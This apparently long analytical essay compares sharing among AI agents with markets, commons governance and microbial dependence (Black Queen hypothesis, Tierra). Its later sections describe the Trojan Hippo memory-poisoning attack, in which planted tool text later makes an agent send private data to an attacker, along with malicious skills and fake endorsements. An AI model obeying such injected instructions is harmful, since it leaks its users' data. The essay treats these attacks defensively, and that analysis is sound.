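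Agents could haggle instead of accepting a posted price. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and they expect pressure towards ever faster negotiation. Haggling over cheap calls would be wasteful. If two agents each spend a cent on tokens to bargain over a call worth 2 cents, they use up the entire gain. Posted prices avoid this waste and protect owners whose agents bargain badly.

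Speed creates a different risk when prices change automatically. Tomašev and colleagues point to the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. If a provider raises its price when requests queue, thousands of instances of the same model might all switch to the same alternative and overload it. People make similar mistakes, but usually slowly enough for somebody to step in. With agents, owners have to set spending caps and rate limits in advance.

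### Swapping instead of paying

Reciprocity can support sharing without money. The best-known evidence from software comes from file-sharing networks, although people made the choices. Gnutella users could download files whether or not they offered any. Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman measured the network in 2000 and found that nearly 70% of users shared nothing, while the top 1% of sharing computers returned almost half of all responses. The network still worked because only a few people had to offer a file for others to get it, but those few supplied most of the bandwidth.

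BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, made downloading depend partly on uploading. It splits a file into pieces, so two people downloading the same file usually each have pieces the other lacks. A computer sends data to the few partners that have recently sent it the most, and reviews this choice about every ten seconds. It also occasionally tries a random partner, because a newcomer has nothing to offer yet. Thomas Locher and colleagues exploited these random trials in 2006 with a program that downloaded whole files without uploading anything. The exchange rule also gives people no reason to keep uploading once they have the file, or to create the file at all.

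Skills are harder to barter than data. They don't divide into pieces, and an agent that needs a shopping skill may have nothing that the skill's author wants that day, which is the usual argument for money over barter. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) studies a data-swapping contract for groups such as hospitals that can't legally sell their records. Each pair of agents swaps data one for one, up to the size of the smaller collection. If one has collected 10 records and the other 4, each gives the other 4.

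The contract can lead ten identical agents to collect the efficient amount of data without any payments. In the earlier square-root example, Y units of data are worth √Y to each of the ten agents, and a unit costs 1 to collect. If the agents share everything, they stop at a total of a quarter of a unit, although 25 units would be best. Under the contract, an agent that collects one unit less also receives one unit less from each of the other nine. It loses ten units to save the cost of one, so it keeps collecting until ten more units would be worth only 1 to it. It reaches that point at 25 units, having collected 2.5 itself and received 22.5 from the others.

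The agents can also get stuck far below that level. If each agent expects the others to collect only 0.025 units, it gains nothing by collecting more, and the group again stops at a quarter of a unit. Hakim and colleagues prove that the highest of these equilibria is best for every agent and show how to compute it. If a coordinator asks the agents for their costs and benefits and can enforce the result, no agent gains by lying.

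The contract withholds some data that would cost nothing to copy. The agent with 4 records doesn't get its partner's other 6, because the threat of missing out makes agents collect records. The contract also counts records without measuring their quality. Hospitals know their partners and can audit them, but a registry open to strangers would need to check quality as well as quantity, because a language model could invent plausible records for much less than it costs to collect real ones.

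When the agents' owners compete, swaps that benefit each pair can leave everyone worse off. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (Yang and Kandasamy, 2026) models firms that gain from each good they receive and lose when a competitor gets one. Suppose three competing agents each have one skill that the others lack. An agent gains 1 when it gets a new skill and loses 0.6 each time a competitor gets one. If two agents swap skills, each has a net gain of 0.4, while the third loses 1.2. Every pair therefore has a reason to swap. But once all three pairs have swapped, each agent has gained 2 from its own new skills and lost 2.4 from its competitors' new skills, so it is 0.4 worse off than if no one had swapped.

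In this example, the agents share more than is good for them, so a registry can't assume that a voluntary swap helps its members as a group. The sharing may still benefit others, such as customers of competing firms that all have better tools.

Yang and Kandasamy also design a protocol that proposes swaps, starting with the pairs that compete least. An agent does best by accepting every proposal as long as the others do too. But the planner has to know which goods each agent holds, and they prove that in some cases no protocol can both continue until no worthwhile swaps remain and get agents to report their holdings honestly. An agent with many goods can claim to have few, receive copies of things it already has, and use up swaps that a competitor needed. Agents in the model also may not pass on what they receive. Firms enforce such bans with contracts and the threat of exclusion, but an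 agent could evade one by rewording a skill and republishing it under another name.

Credits make reciprocity possible when two agents don't need each other's help at the same time. *SwarmHarness* (Jose, 2026) proposes a network in which owners of idle computers earn credits by running tasks for others and spend them on tasks of their own. When several computers contribute to a task, the network divides the credits according to an approximate Shapley value. Each computer keeps its own balance, and whoever submits a task signs the credits for it. The network has no central bank or blockchain.

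Keeping the records this way takes few resources but makes cheating easier. The balances aren't consistent across the network, so an owner who edits one may be hard to catch. A computer's trust score also rises when it receives credits, and the network sends more tasks to computers with high scores. Someone with two computers could raise both scores by having them send tasks to each other, passing the same credits back and forth.

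Software may also be able to make promises that people can't. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two programs can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code. Each owner submits a program that cooperates only if the other program is identical, and neither gains by submitting something else. A short script that releases a skill only when a matching one arrives could make such a commitment. A language model can't easily do so, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour by reading its weights, and an owner could display one program while running another. A more realistic approach is to put the promise in a small program that both sides can check, and let the language models decide only whether to use it.

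### Reputation, and who bears the punishment

Reputation extends reciprocity beyond two partners. *Comparative Ecology* illustrates the logic of reciprocity with Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which pairs of programs played the prisoner's dilemma for about 200 moves on average. On each move, both programs earned 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they both cheated. If only one cheated, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The winner, TIT FOR TAT, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. Over 200 moves, two such programs score 600 each. A program that always cheats earns 5 on its first move against TIT FOR TAT and 1 on each later move, for a total of 204.

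A cheat that could return under a new name before every move would get 5 each time, or 1,000 in total. Retaliation works only if the victim, or others who have heard about the cheating, can recognise the cheat. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded in 2001 that when new names are easy to get, communities have to treat newcomers with suspicion until they have earned trust. This puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage because they might be old cheats.

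Buyers value a good record. In an experiment on eBay, Resnick and colleagues had one seller offer matched lots of vintage postcards under an established name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay about 8% more to the established name. But the risk of losing a good record deters fraud only as much as the record is worth to the seller. If a good record lets an agent charge 10 cents more per job and takes 50 jobs to rebuild, the agent's owner loses $5 by abandoning it, which may prevent a $2 fraud but not a $500 one.

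Early data on agents' ratings is discouraging. According to ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a dashboard that tracks a public system for registering and rating agents, ten addresses wrote 38% of 817,827 ratings. About 89% of rated agents had only one rater. The dashboard has no named author, and a few addresses might rate many agents for legitimate reasons, such as automated testing. But a buyer who sees one good rating can't tell whether it came from a customer or the agent's owner.

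Copying makes it unclear what a rating describes. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, and the owner can change any of these without changing the agent's name. A thousand agents with different names may also run on the same model and share its faults. Human workers rarely share faults so exactly. When one agent fails seriously, buyers therefore have a reason to test the others before the failure happens again. But if buyers avoid every agent that runs on the model, they also punish owners who have already corrected the problem with better instructions or checks.

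Punishing the agent itself may achieve little. Miller and Drexler mention, as a difference from human markets, that programs aren't hurt when they go broke. That removes a moral cost of competition, but it also weakens deterrence. If a registry bans an agent, its owner can start another copy that has never heard of the ban. The loss has to reach somebody who can change the agents' behaviour, such as an owner who forfeits a deposit or a developer who loses customers. (The models in the earlier sanctioning experiments lost only tokens in a game, so those experiments don't test this.)

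Punishment can also make cheating rarer without deterring any agent, if agents that cheat receive less work and their owners stop running them. This selection requires owners to notice which agents lose money, and it fails if cheating is profitable for the owner.

### Rules for a shared resource

Users of a limited resource can also govern it together. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that communities had long managed, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule limited grazing and was easy to check because villagers couldn't fake their stores of hay. Ostrom identified eight principles that most of the lasting arrangements shared.

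| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for agents that share an endpoint |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Access keys, each tied to an owner |
| Rules that fit local conditions and balance use with contribution | Quotas that follow measured load and what each owner pays |
| Users take part in changing the rules | Votes for owners, not for agents |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Usage logs that all members can inspect |
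| Penalties that start small and rise | Slower service first, and exclusion only later |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | An arbiter that can suspend charges until a person decides |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | A platform that lets members set their own limits |
| Several layers of rules for large systems | Owners' budgets within a registry's limits, within the law |

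Software makes some of these remedies easier to apply. Logging every call takes little work, while a village has to send someone to count cows, and a server can apply a limit without anyone having to confront a neighbour. Small initial penalties also make sense for agents, because much overuse probably comes from bugs, such as a loop that can send as many requests as a deliberate abuser.

Other principles depend on things that agents lack. Villagers know one another and expect their children to use the same pasture, whereas an agent may exist for one task. Allocating quotas or votes per agent also works badly, because an owner can start more agents. If an endpoint's 1,000 calls an hour are split equally among ten agents with different owners, an owner who starts ten more raises its share from 10% to 55%. Miller and Drexler warned that giving each program one vote would lead to the immediate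 creation of vast numbers of useless programs. Törbel's rule suggests tying use instead to something an owner can't increase just by starting more agents, such as the money or computing power it contributes to the pool.

The principles also suit some capabilities better than others. Ostrom studied resources that users could deplete, which are a good model for processor time or reviewers' attention but are little help in working out how to get someone to write a skill.

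In 2026, several papers applied the broader idea of institutions to AI agents. *Institutional AI* argues that training each model to behave well may not be enough, and that researchers should also study how roles, incentives, observability and accountability shape the behaviour of the whole system. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* takes a similar approach and cites Ostrom. The workshop poster *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, describes shared code, databases and computing power as "artificial commons" in which agents that behave well individually can still produce bad results together.

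The earlier experiments give this argument some support because copies of the same model contributed more or less depending on what they could see of one another. This shows that rules matter, but not which rules would work among agents with different owners. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) offers seven principles of its own and calls for experiments that systematically compare institutional arrangements. Until someone runs those experiments, Ostrom's principles are better treated as hypotheses about agents than as findings.

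Rules also need someone with the power to enforce them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can change a rule or stop an agent on its own authority. Where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, each has to rely on the others to keep the agreement. The open internet has no central authority, so any governance has to come from many separate bodies. Ostrom's communities most resemble the organisations with agreed rules. Their methods could plausibly work for a consortium of ten firms, but probably not for a public endpoint with millions of anonymous callers.

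### Paying from outside

When users can't or won't pay, someone else may. Governments fund basic research, donors pay for Wikipedia's servers, and volunteers give time or equipment. Jose notes that BOINC, which runs scientific computations on volunteers' idle computers, has used more than five million machines without paying for them. Jose regards the lack of payment as a weakness, but the number of machines also shows how much people will give to a cause they like.

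A subsidy only has to cover the part of the cost that the author doesn't recover. The skill in the earlier example cost $8 to write and saved its author $2, so a little over $6 would be enough to get it written. But it is hard to know which skills wouldn't be written without a subsidy. A funder that offers $7 for every useful skill will also pay agents that would have written theirs anyway.

AI agents make subsidies easier to abuse. If the funder pays for each published skill, a model can write a thousand poor ones overnight. If it pays for each download, an owner can have their other agents download the skill. Covering the blockchain fees on x402 payments is a subsidy that can be abused in the same way, because it makes fake payments cheap.

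Matching schemes have a related weakness, because one donor can pose as many. In 2019, Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a formula, now known as quadratic funding, that favours projects with many small donors. It adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the sum, and a sponsor pays the difference between the result and the total donated. One person who gives $9 attracts no match, because the square of √9 is 9. If the same person gives $1 under each of nine names, the formula yields $81 and the sponsor adds $72. An open registry could use such a formula only if it knew who was behind each agent.

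Rewarding results the funder can measure is safer. Miller and Drexler suggest that outside funders pay only for end results and let programs within the market decide which intermediate work to buy. This should suit a funder that wants, say, a set of tests to pass, but it doesn't help with work whose value is hard to see, such as a check that finds nothing wrong.

Yet shared checks may be the best use of outside money. In the earlier example, a thousand owners each paid $1 to check an $8 skill because they couldn't rely on one another's checks. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reuse checks. The system controls what an agent can take from its stored memory. Material from websites and tools stays hidden from the main agent until a person or a language model has reviewed and confirmed the exact content. In a community, each confirmation also counts as an endorsement.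 Once an item has enough endorsements, other users can load it without checking it themselves. If someone rejects it, a panel of later users decides whether it stays.

If each check costs $1 and an item needs ten endorsements, the thousand owners would spend $10 instead of $1,000. Real savings would be smaller, because people also want items that few others use. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation of 120 users who shared 122 items, each user needed 38% fewer approvals than when working alone. Raising the threshold from 3 to 14 added only 0.64 approvals per user and lowered the calculated upper bound on the risk of endorsing a malicious item by a factor of 58.

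The first ten users still pay for checks that benefit everyone else, and an owner in no hurry can wait for them to do so. A donor could remove this incentive by paying $10 for the ten checks, which would save the group $990.

The protection depends on how many of the ten endorsers an attacker controls. Suppose, ignoring the panel, that an honest reviewer catches a malicious item 80% of the time. If all ten endorsements must come from honest reviewers working independently, the item gets through about once in ten million attempts. If the attacker controls nine identities, only one honest reviewer has to make a mistake, and the chance rises to 20%. An attacker with ten identities can supply every endorsement. PerMIT's mathematical guarantees assume a cap on the attacker's identities, so some other system has to enforce that cap.

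Reviewers that run on the same model also weaken the protection. If they all miss the same malicious items, ten endorsements protect no better than one, and the chance of failure is again 20%. Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewers from diverse models for this reason, although in their live tests a single model family wrote, checked and reviewed the items in each community.

In those tests, communities of up to 90 agents built shared advice for telecom support tasks. The researchers submitted 12 items with malicious instructions, and none was approved for general use. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a process that approved one in five such items on average would still reject all 12 about 7% of the time. In the largest communities, the advice raised the average task score of new agents from 0.65 to 0.80 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GLM-5 already scored 0.96 without help and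 barely improved. Funding would therefore achieve more where agents still fail often.

### Trade, predation and theft

Miller and Drexler also argue that markets favour trade over predation, because an ecosystem's basic rules determine which strategies survive. Animals can take food by force, so predators evolve better teeth and prey better armour, and both spend energy on the contest. Trees grow tall trunks to shade their neighbours, although they would get the same light if they all stayed low. In a market where nobody can take anything by force, an agent gets what it needs only by offering something in return. Strategies that produce useful things and buy carefully should then spread.

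As evidence, the paper points out that ecology textbooks are full of food webs, while economics textbooks are full of trade networks. This evidence is indirect, because textbooks may only reflect what interests researchers in each field. The paper's reasoning is sound, but it assumes that theft is impossible. Police and courts make theft risky in human markets. Miller and Drexler expected software to make it impossible through encapsulation, which prevents one program from reaching into another, and through currency that nobody can forge.

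This still largely holds for the assets they had in mind. Breaking the cryptography of a payment system is extremely hard, and a well-isolated program can't read another's memory. But isolation can fail, as it did before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Language models have also given attackers a method that doesn't require breaking anything, because an agent reads text from strangers and may follow instructions hidden in it. In an attack called Trojan Hippo, malicious text from a tool enters an agent's memory and stays there until a later session, when it makes the agent send private data to the attacker. Jiang and colleagues tested four models with several kinds of memory. With no defence, the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time against Kimi-K2.5, up to 25% against GLM-5, up to 20% against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

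No software rule stops the agent from sending data that it is allowed to send. Miller and Drexler would probably classify tricking the agent into sending it as fraud, not theft, and they counted on wary buyers to drive fraud out. That works when a buyer can inspect an offer and reject it, but a hidden instruction can affect the agent's judgement while it is reading the offer.

PerMIT restores part of the missing barrier. It comes with a proof, its core checked by computer, that hidden material can reach a sensitive action only after someone has confirmed it. Attacks succeeded in up to 10% of tests when the gate approved every request, and in none when a language model checked the requests. Attackers in the tests couldn't adapt their text to the checking model, though, so a determined attacker might do better. The protection also isn't absolute or free, as a law of physics would be, because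 it depends on checks that somebody has to pay for.

Copying doesn't fit the premise either. When someone copies a skill, the author loses only future income. Encapsulation protects that income only while the skill stays on the author's server, and it doesn't stop a rival from training on a language model's answers.

Miller and Drexler also expected computational markets to have no equivalent of pollution, because processor time, memory and bandwidth would have owners who charge for them. Website operators own their servers, but most let strangers use them for free, since charging human readers would cost more than it brought in. Crawlers and live agents now get the same free access. Cheaper metering may eventually make the 1988 prediction more accurate for websites, if operators can charge agents without shutting out people.

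## How far does the comparison with microbes and digital organisms hold?

Microbes share useful substances without prices, contracts or reputations. Some species have lost abilities they need to survive, and now depend on what their neighbours supply. Computer programs that evolve in a simulated world have come to depend on one another in a similar way. If AI agents follow this pattern, each will drop the capabilities it can borrow, and more and more agents will rely on fewer producers.

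### How microbes lose what their neighbours provide

*Prochlorococcus*, a tiny ocean bacterium, is the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. It is vulnerable to hydrogen peroxide, which forms when sunlight acts on organic matter dissolved in seawater. In filtered seawater with no other microbes, a few hours of sun can produce enough peroxide to kill it. Many related bacteria have *katG*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down peroxide, but no *Prochlorococcus* genome sequenced by 2012 contained this gene.

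*The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) explains in four steps how a species could lose such a basic defence.

1. The function is costly. The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean, and a cell without *katG* needs about 0.2% less iron.
2. The function is leaky, meaning that part of its benefit escapes to neighbours. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water, so a cell that destroys the peroxide inside itself also lowers the concentration outside.
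3. When neighbours remove enough peroxide, a mutant that has lost the gene grows slightly faster than its ancestors and spreads.
4. As producers become rare, peroxide builds up and the advantage of losing the gene fades. The loss stops before the function disappears from the community.

The Black Queen Hypothesis takes its name from the card game Hearts, where players try to avoid the queen of spades but somebody always ends up with her. Morris and colleagues call the microbes left with the burdensome function "helpers" and those that have lost it "beneficiaries".

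A mutant that loses the gene spreads when the benefit of the loss, B, is greater than the cost, C. If the ancestor needs an amount Q of iron per cell and the mutant needs q, then B = (Q − q)/Q, or about 0.002 for *katG*. Let K be the protection a cell needs to grow at full speed and k the protection the mutant gets from its neighbours. If the mutant can't survive alone, and growth rises in proportion to protection, then C = (K − k)/K. Because B is so small, a mutant that depends on its neighbours can spread only if they supply more than 99.8% of the protection it needs to grow at full speed.

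Where it is, though, a small saving is enough for a mutant's descendants to take over. Morris and colleagues estimate that, with one doubling a day, a single mutant's descendants would make up 99% of a world population of 10²⁵ cells in less than 125 years.

Whether the ancestors survive depends on whether other species also provide protection. If the ancestors are the only source, they coexist with the mutants at the point where both grow equally fast. If unrelated species provide enough protection, the mutants replace their ancestors completely, which is presumably what happened in *Prochlorococcus*. The evidence for this history is indirect. Most of the closely related *Synechococcus* bacteria sequenced at the time had *katG*, so the common ancestor probably had it too. The gene also moves between species fairly often, so *Prochlorococcus* would probably have picked it up again if it were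 worth having.

The original paper attributed most of the help to bacteria that feed on organic matter. In *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress* (Calfee, Bowden and Zinser, 2025), the helpers include competitors that also photosynthesize. When the researchers raised peroxide gradually over a day, as sunlight does, more than 99.9% of *Prochlorococcus* cells growing alone died. About 90% died when *Synechococcus* or either of two kinds of tiny algae was present, and peroxide killed none when the bacterium *Alteromonas* was present.

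These rivals' contribution in the ocean is uncertain. At the paper's rates per cell, they account for about a tenth of the peroxide removed if *Alteromonas*-like helpers are common, and just over half if those helpers are ten times rarer. Both figures assume that all the rivals make the enzyme, an assumption Calfee and colleagues think is probably too generous.

The rivals use resources to make the enzyme, and it keeps a competitor alive. The heavy user in an earlier example avoided this by keeping its skill private. *Synechococcus* can't do the same, because it can't protect itself without also cleaning the water around it.

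### How a 1% share keeps producers going

A function can survive even if almost all of its benefit leaks to others, as long as the producer keeps a little. In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009), Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden studied baker's yeast growing on sucrose (table sugar). The yeast makes invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars just outside the cell membrane. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the producing cell captures only about 1% of these sugars, and the rest drift away to nearby cells.

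Gore and colleagues mixed normal yeast with a strain that doesn't make the enzyme. Non-producers could spread among producers, but under many conditions producers could also spread among non-producers, so the two strains usually coexisted. This is a snowdrift game, named after two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each driver would rather clear the snow alone than stay stuck.

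A share of 1% can be enough because the first bit of sugar matters far more to a starving cell than the last bit does to a well-fed one. Suppose growth equals the square root of the sugar a cell gets, and making the enzyme costs 0.02. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

| Producers in the population | Growth of a producer | Growth of a non-producer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.08 | 0 |
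| About 6% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Almost all | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at about 6% producers. If growth rose in direct proportion to sugar, the private share would add only 0.01 to growth at every point in the table. That is less than the growth a producer gives up, so producers would die out, just as nobody contributes in the linear public goods game. Producers also do better when they keep more of the sugar. With a private share of 4% in this example, producing is just about worthwhile even when everyone else produces. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports an effect in this direction in a microbial population.

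Non-producers don't necessarily burden the group, either. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) found that yeast populations don't always do best when every cell makes the enzyme. A registry with many readers and few authors may likewise be working well.

The yeast researchers engineered their non-producers, but dependence can also evolve during an experiment. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* (Hesse and O'Brien, 2024) describes populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that grew in a medium containing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Within 2,000 generations, some of the bacteria had lost the ability to make their own amino acids.

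Another experiment they describe, by Adkins-Jablonsky and colleagues, tested which of two strains would end up as the helper. One strain of *E. coli* fed on the sugar mannose and the other on galactose, and both carried a gene for breaking down the antibiotic ampicillin. In 15 of 18 populations, the galactose strain lost its resistance and relied on the mannose strain. The mannose strain had less natural resistance to the drug, so it gained more from the gene and was more likely to keep it. For the same reason, the agent that most needs a tool may be left to maintain it.

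But leakage doesn't always lead to dependence. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* tracked individual *E. coli* cells that couldn't make an amino acid. Normal neighbours leaked so little of it that these mutants grew poorly, and mutants that sat close together grew even worse because they drained the same small supply. They outgrew normal cells only with added amino acids or when neighbours leaked more than a threshold amount. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* adds that even when such mutants arise, they won't necessarily coexist with producers for long.

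### Is dependence the same as cooperation?

Hesse and O'Brien object to describing this kind of dependence as cooperation. Under the definition they use, a cooperative trait has to benefit the recipient and has to have evolved at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants didn't evolve to produce it for them. Similarly, a microbe that destroys peroxide does so to protect itself, and would do the same if *Prochlorococcus* didn't exist.

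They also point out that most evidence for the Black Queen hypothesis comes from comparing genomes after the species have changed. Such comparisons often can't show whether one species lost an ability or another gained the ability to live on its neighbour's waste. The difference matters because a species that has lost an ability usually still competes with its helper for the same food, while one that evolves to eat waste may compete less.

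Morris and colleagues also hesitate to call beneficiaries cheaters, because helpers are not necessarily harmed. Bacteria that protect *Prochlorococcus* from peroxide may feed on the carbon it fixes, so both could benefit. Dependence can become cooperation, as Hesse and O'Brien define it, if each species comes to rely on the other and then evolves to release more than it would for its own needs.

Whether a behavior counts as cooperation affects how well it will survive a change in circumstances. In the shared-store experiment described earlier, agents saved values for their own use and unknown partners read them. If a way to save private notes with fewer resources became available, the agents would probably switch to it and their partners would get nothing. An agent that publishes because others benefit or reward it would have a reason to continue.

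A producer might even gain from leaking something it needs. *The advantage of leakage of essential metabolites and resultant symbiosis* (Yamagishi, Saito and Kaneko, 2019) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model of a cell. In one version, the cell can turn its food into either of two substances. It uses the first to make enzymes and the machinery that builds them, and the second as raw material for growth. One of those enzymes speeds up production of the first substance, so the cell can put too much food into enzymes and too little into raw material. If the cell leaks some of the first substance, it makes less of the enzyme, so more food goes into the second substance and the cell grows faster.

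A cell can't benefit from a leak if every reaction simply turns one substance into others, because the leak then only leaves the cell with less. The benefit requires reactions in which one substance affects what happens to another. A cell living alone can benefit, but in a crowd the substance builds up outside and so leaks out more slowly. Neighbours that consume it then help the leaker by keeping the outside concentration low. Yamagishi and colleagues find in simulations that leakers and consumers can coexist and make each other grow faster.

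The closest parallel for an agent is probably its prompt. An agent that moves old results out of a crowded prompt and into a shared store may do its own work better, even if nobody else reads them. Copying the results without removing them from the prompt wouldn't have this effect. The microbial result comes from a model, so it shows that leakage can be beneficial, but not that this explains most of what microbes release.

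### Parasites in a computer's memory

Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, is closer to software agents because its inhabitants exposed code. They were short programs that competed for memory and processor time in a simulated computer. Ray wrote only the ancestor, a program of 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, requested a free block of memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and released the copy with its own processor. Random errors changed some instructions. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that made errors moved up the queue.

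Each program could read and execute code anywhere, but could write only to its own memory and to the block it had requested for its offspring. A program found a routine by searching outward from its current position for a matching marker. If it lacked its own copy of the routine, it continued searching into a neighbour's code and used whatever it found there.

This made parasites possible. Ray found 45-instruction programs that could measure themselves and request memory but had no copying routine, so they ran a neighbour's. A single mutation could produce such a parasite by changing the marker in front of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and left the routine out of its offspring. With 45 instructions to copy instead of 80, parasites replicated almost twice as fast as their hosts.

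A parasite used its own processor to run the host's code, so the host lost no processor time. Like the text of a skill, the copying routine was non-rival. Parasites harmed hosts by competing for memory, which they filled with their offspring. When hosts became scarce, parasites had no copying routine within reach and stopped reproducing, so their numbers fell and hosts could recover. This fits the four steps of the Black Queen hypothesis well: copying the routine took time, other programs exposed it, losing it was an advantage while hosts were common, and that advantage faded as hosts grew rare.

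Hosts then evolved immunity to the original parasites, and parasites evolved that could get around it. Later hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite's processor entered the copying routine of one of these hosts, the host's code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of what to copy with the host's own location and length. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the host. Such hosts could drive parasites to extinction.

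After the parasites had gone, closely related programs filled the memory, and some evolved that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbours' code to pass control back. Very short programs then appeared between these neighbours and captured the processors as control passed from one to the next. So a group of near-identical cooperators could still be exploited by outsiders.

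Two of Ray's design choices shaped these results. These parasites could evolve because programs were free to execute one another's code. Short programs had an advantage because the standard set-up gave every program the same processor time, regardless of length. Ray could remove most of that advantage by giving each program time in proportion to its length. A registry's operator makes similar choices about permissions and charges, and a flat allowance per agent would reward agents for dropping any capability they can borrow.

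Today's agents can be captured much as the processors in Tierra were. An agent that loads a stranger's skill follows the stranger's instructions using its own computing budget and permissions, and malicious skills exploit this. The trap in Tierra arose by mutation and spread because it worked, but people write malicious skills on purpose, so agents' owners can't count on a long period of harmless borrowing before the first trap appears.

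### Where AI agents differ

The table compares microbes, Tierra's programs and AI agents on five points that affect whether dependence develops and how dangerous it is.

| | Microbes | Programs in Tierra | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a borrower gets | A product, such as sugar or cleaner water | The use of code in a neighbour's memory | A method to copy, or the use of a service |
| What changes behaviour | Mutation and natural selection | Mutation and selection | Design, training and owners' choices |
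| What creates a common interest | Shared genes | Shared code | A shared owner |
| How a lost ability returns | Gene transfer, or new mutations | New mutations | Usually by reinstalling it |
| What limits unpaid use | Keeping part of the product | Evolved defences | Access controls, charges and contracts |

An agent that copies a skill gets the method itself, and the copy keeps working if the author disappears. A yeast cell that absorbs a neighbour's sugar gets only the product and still can't make invertase, so it will need more sugar later. In the fourth step of the Black Queen hypothesis, the product becomes scarce as producers become rare, which gives the remaining producers an advantage. This step fails for copied skills because their text doesn't run out.

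Agents still need the author to maintain a skill, and one that nobody updates may fail for all its users on the same day. Microbes get gradual warning, because each lost producer makes the water a little more dangerous, while agents that rely on one maintainer may get no warning until the maintainer stops. Hosted services are closer to the microbial case, since queues lengthen as providers leave, which makes running one's own service more attractive.

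Unlike bacteria, which can't keep a gene in case their descendants need it, AI agents have owners who can plan ahead. An owner can see that an agent depends on one supplier and keep a backup. If one backup is enough for everybody, though, the owners face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each would rather someone else maintained it.

Selection also acts on differences too small for owners to notice. In a population of 10²⁵ cells, a saving of 0.2% can decide which type survives, but someone with fifty agents would hardly notice a 0.2% saving in tokens. Owners are more likely to drop a capability because it is a nuisance or takes up a lot of space. Automated maintenance could bring back something like blind selection. For example, a program that deletes every tool an agent hasn't used for a month will delete one used only for annual tax returns.

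Foresight also makes it easier to use what the loss frees up. Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues (2024), in *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, simulated cells that could rely on neighbours for an essential product. Non-producers that still carried the old gene no longer needed it, so mutations could gradually turn it into a gene with a new use. New functions then spread several times faster than in a model without sharing, at least when the old gene was more likely to be deleted than duplicated. When the product was very demanding to make, sharing slowed the process. An owner doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations and can use the tokens saved by borrowing one tool to build another.

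*Shared genes or shared weights.* According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. For identical clones r is 1, so selection favours helping whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so one might expect them to help each other as clones do.

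But the rule works because helping a relative leaves more copies of the genes that led to the help. An agent that helps another copy of its model doesn't normally cause anyone to run more copies. Firms with opposed interests may use the same model, and a single firm may use three different models to serve its own interests. For most purposes, the closest equivalent of r is the weight that the agent's controller gives to the other agent's gain. If an agent spends $3 of its owner's money to save another agent $5, the owner gains $2 if it owns both agents and loses $3 if it owns only the first.

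Shared weights could matter because of the developer's incentives. A company that earns money from every copy of its model would benefit if those copies worked well together, because customers might then buy more of them. It could train the model to favour its own copies, which would create something like kinship between agents whose owners compete. But this kinship would result from the developer's business plan, and owners might object to it.

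Microbes limit free riding by physical means, such as capturing part of the product before it drifts away. An agent's owner can also use prices and contracts, at least with parties it can identify, so the comparison with microbes is of little use to a firm selling a hosted tool to known customers. Someone who publishes a skill openly, or runs a website that anonymous agents visit, is more like *Synechococcus*, which cannot charge the microbes that benefit from it. Tierra's programs were protected against overwriting but could not charge for use, and Miller and Drexler thought a market needs both.

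### Do agents lose capabilities at all?

The Black Queen hypothesis concerns gene loss, which reduces the resources a bacterium needs to make a new cell. According to one 2026 survey, agents' tool libraries only grow. If that were true of each agent's own tools, nothing would correspond to gene loss, and the comparison would fail at its third step.

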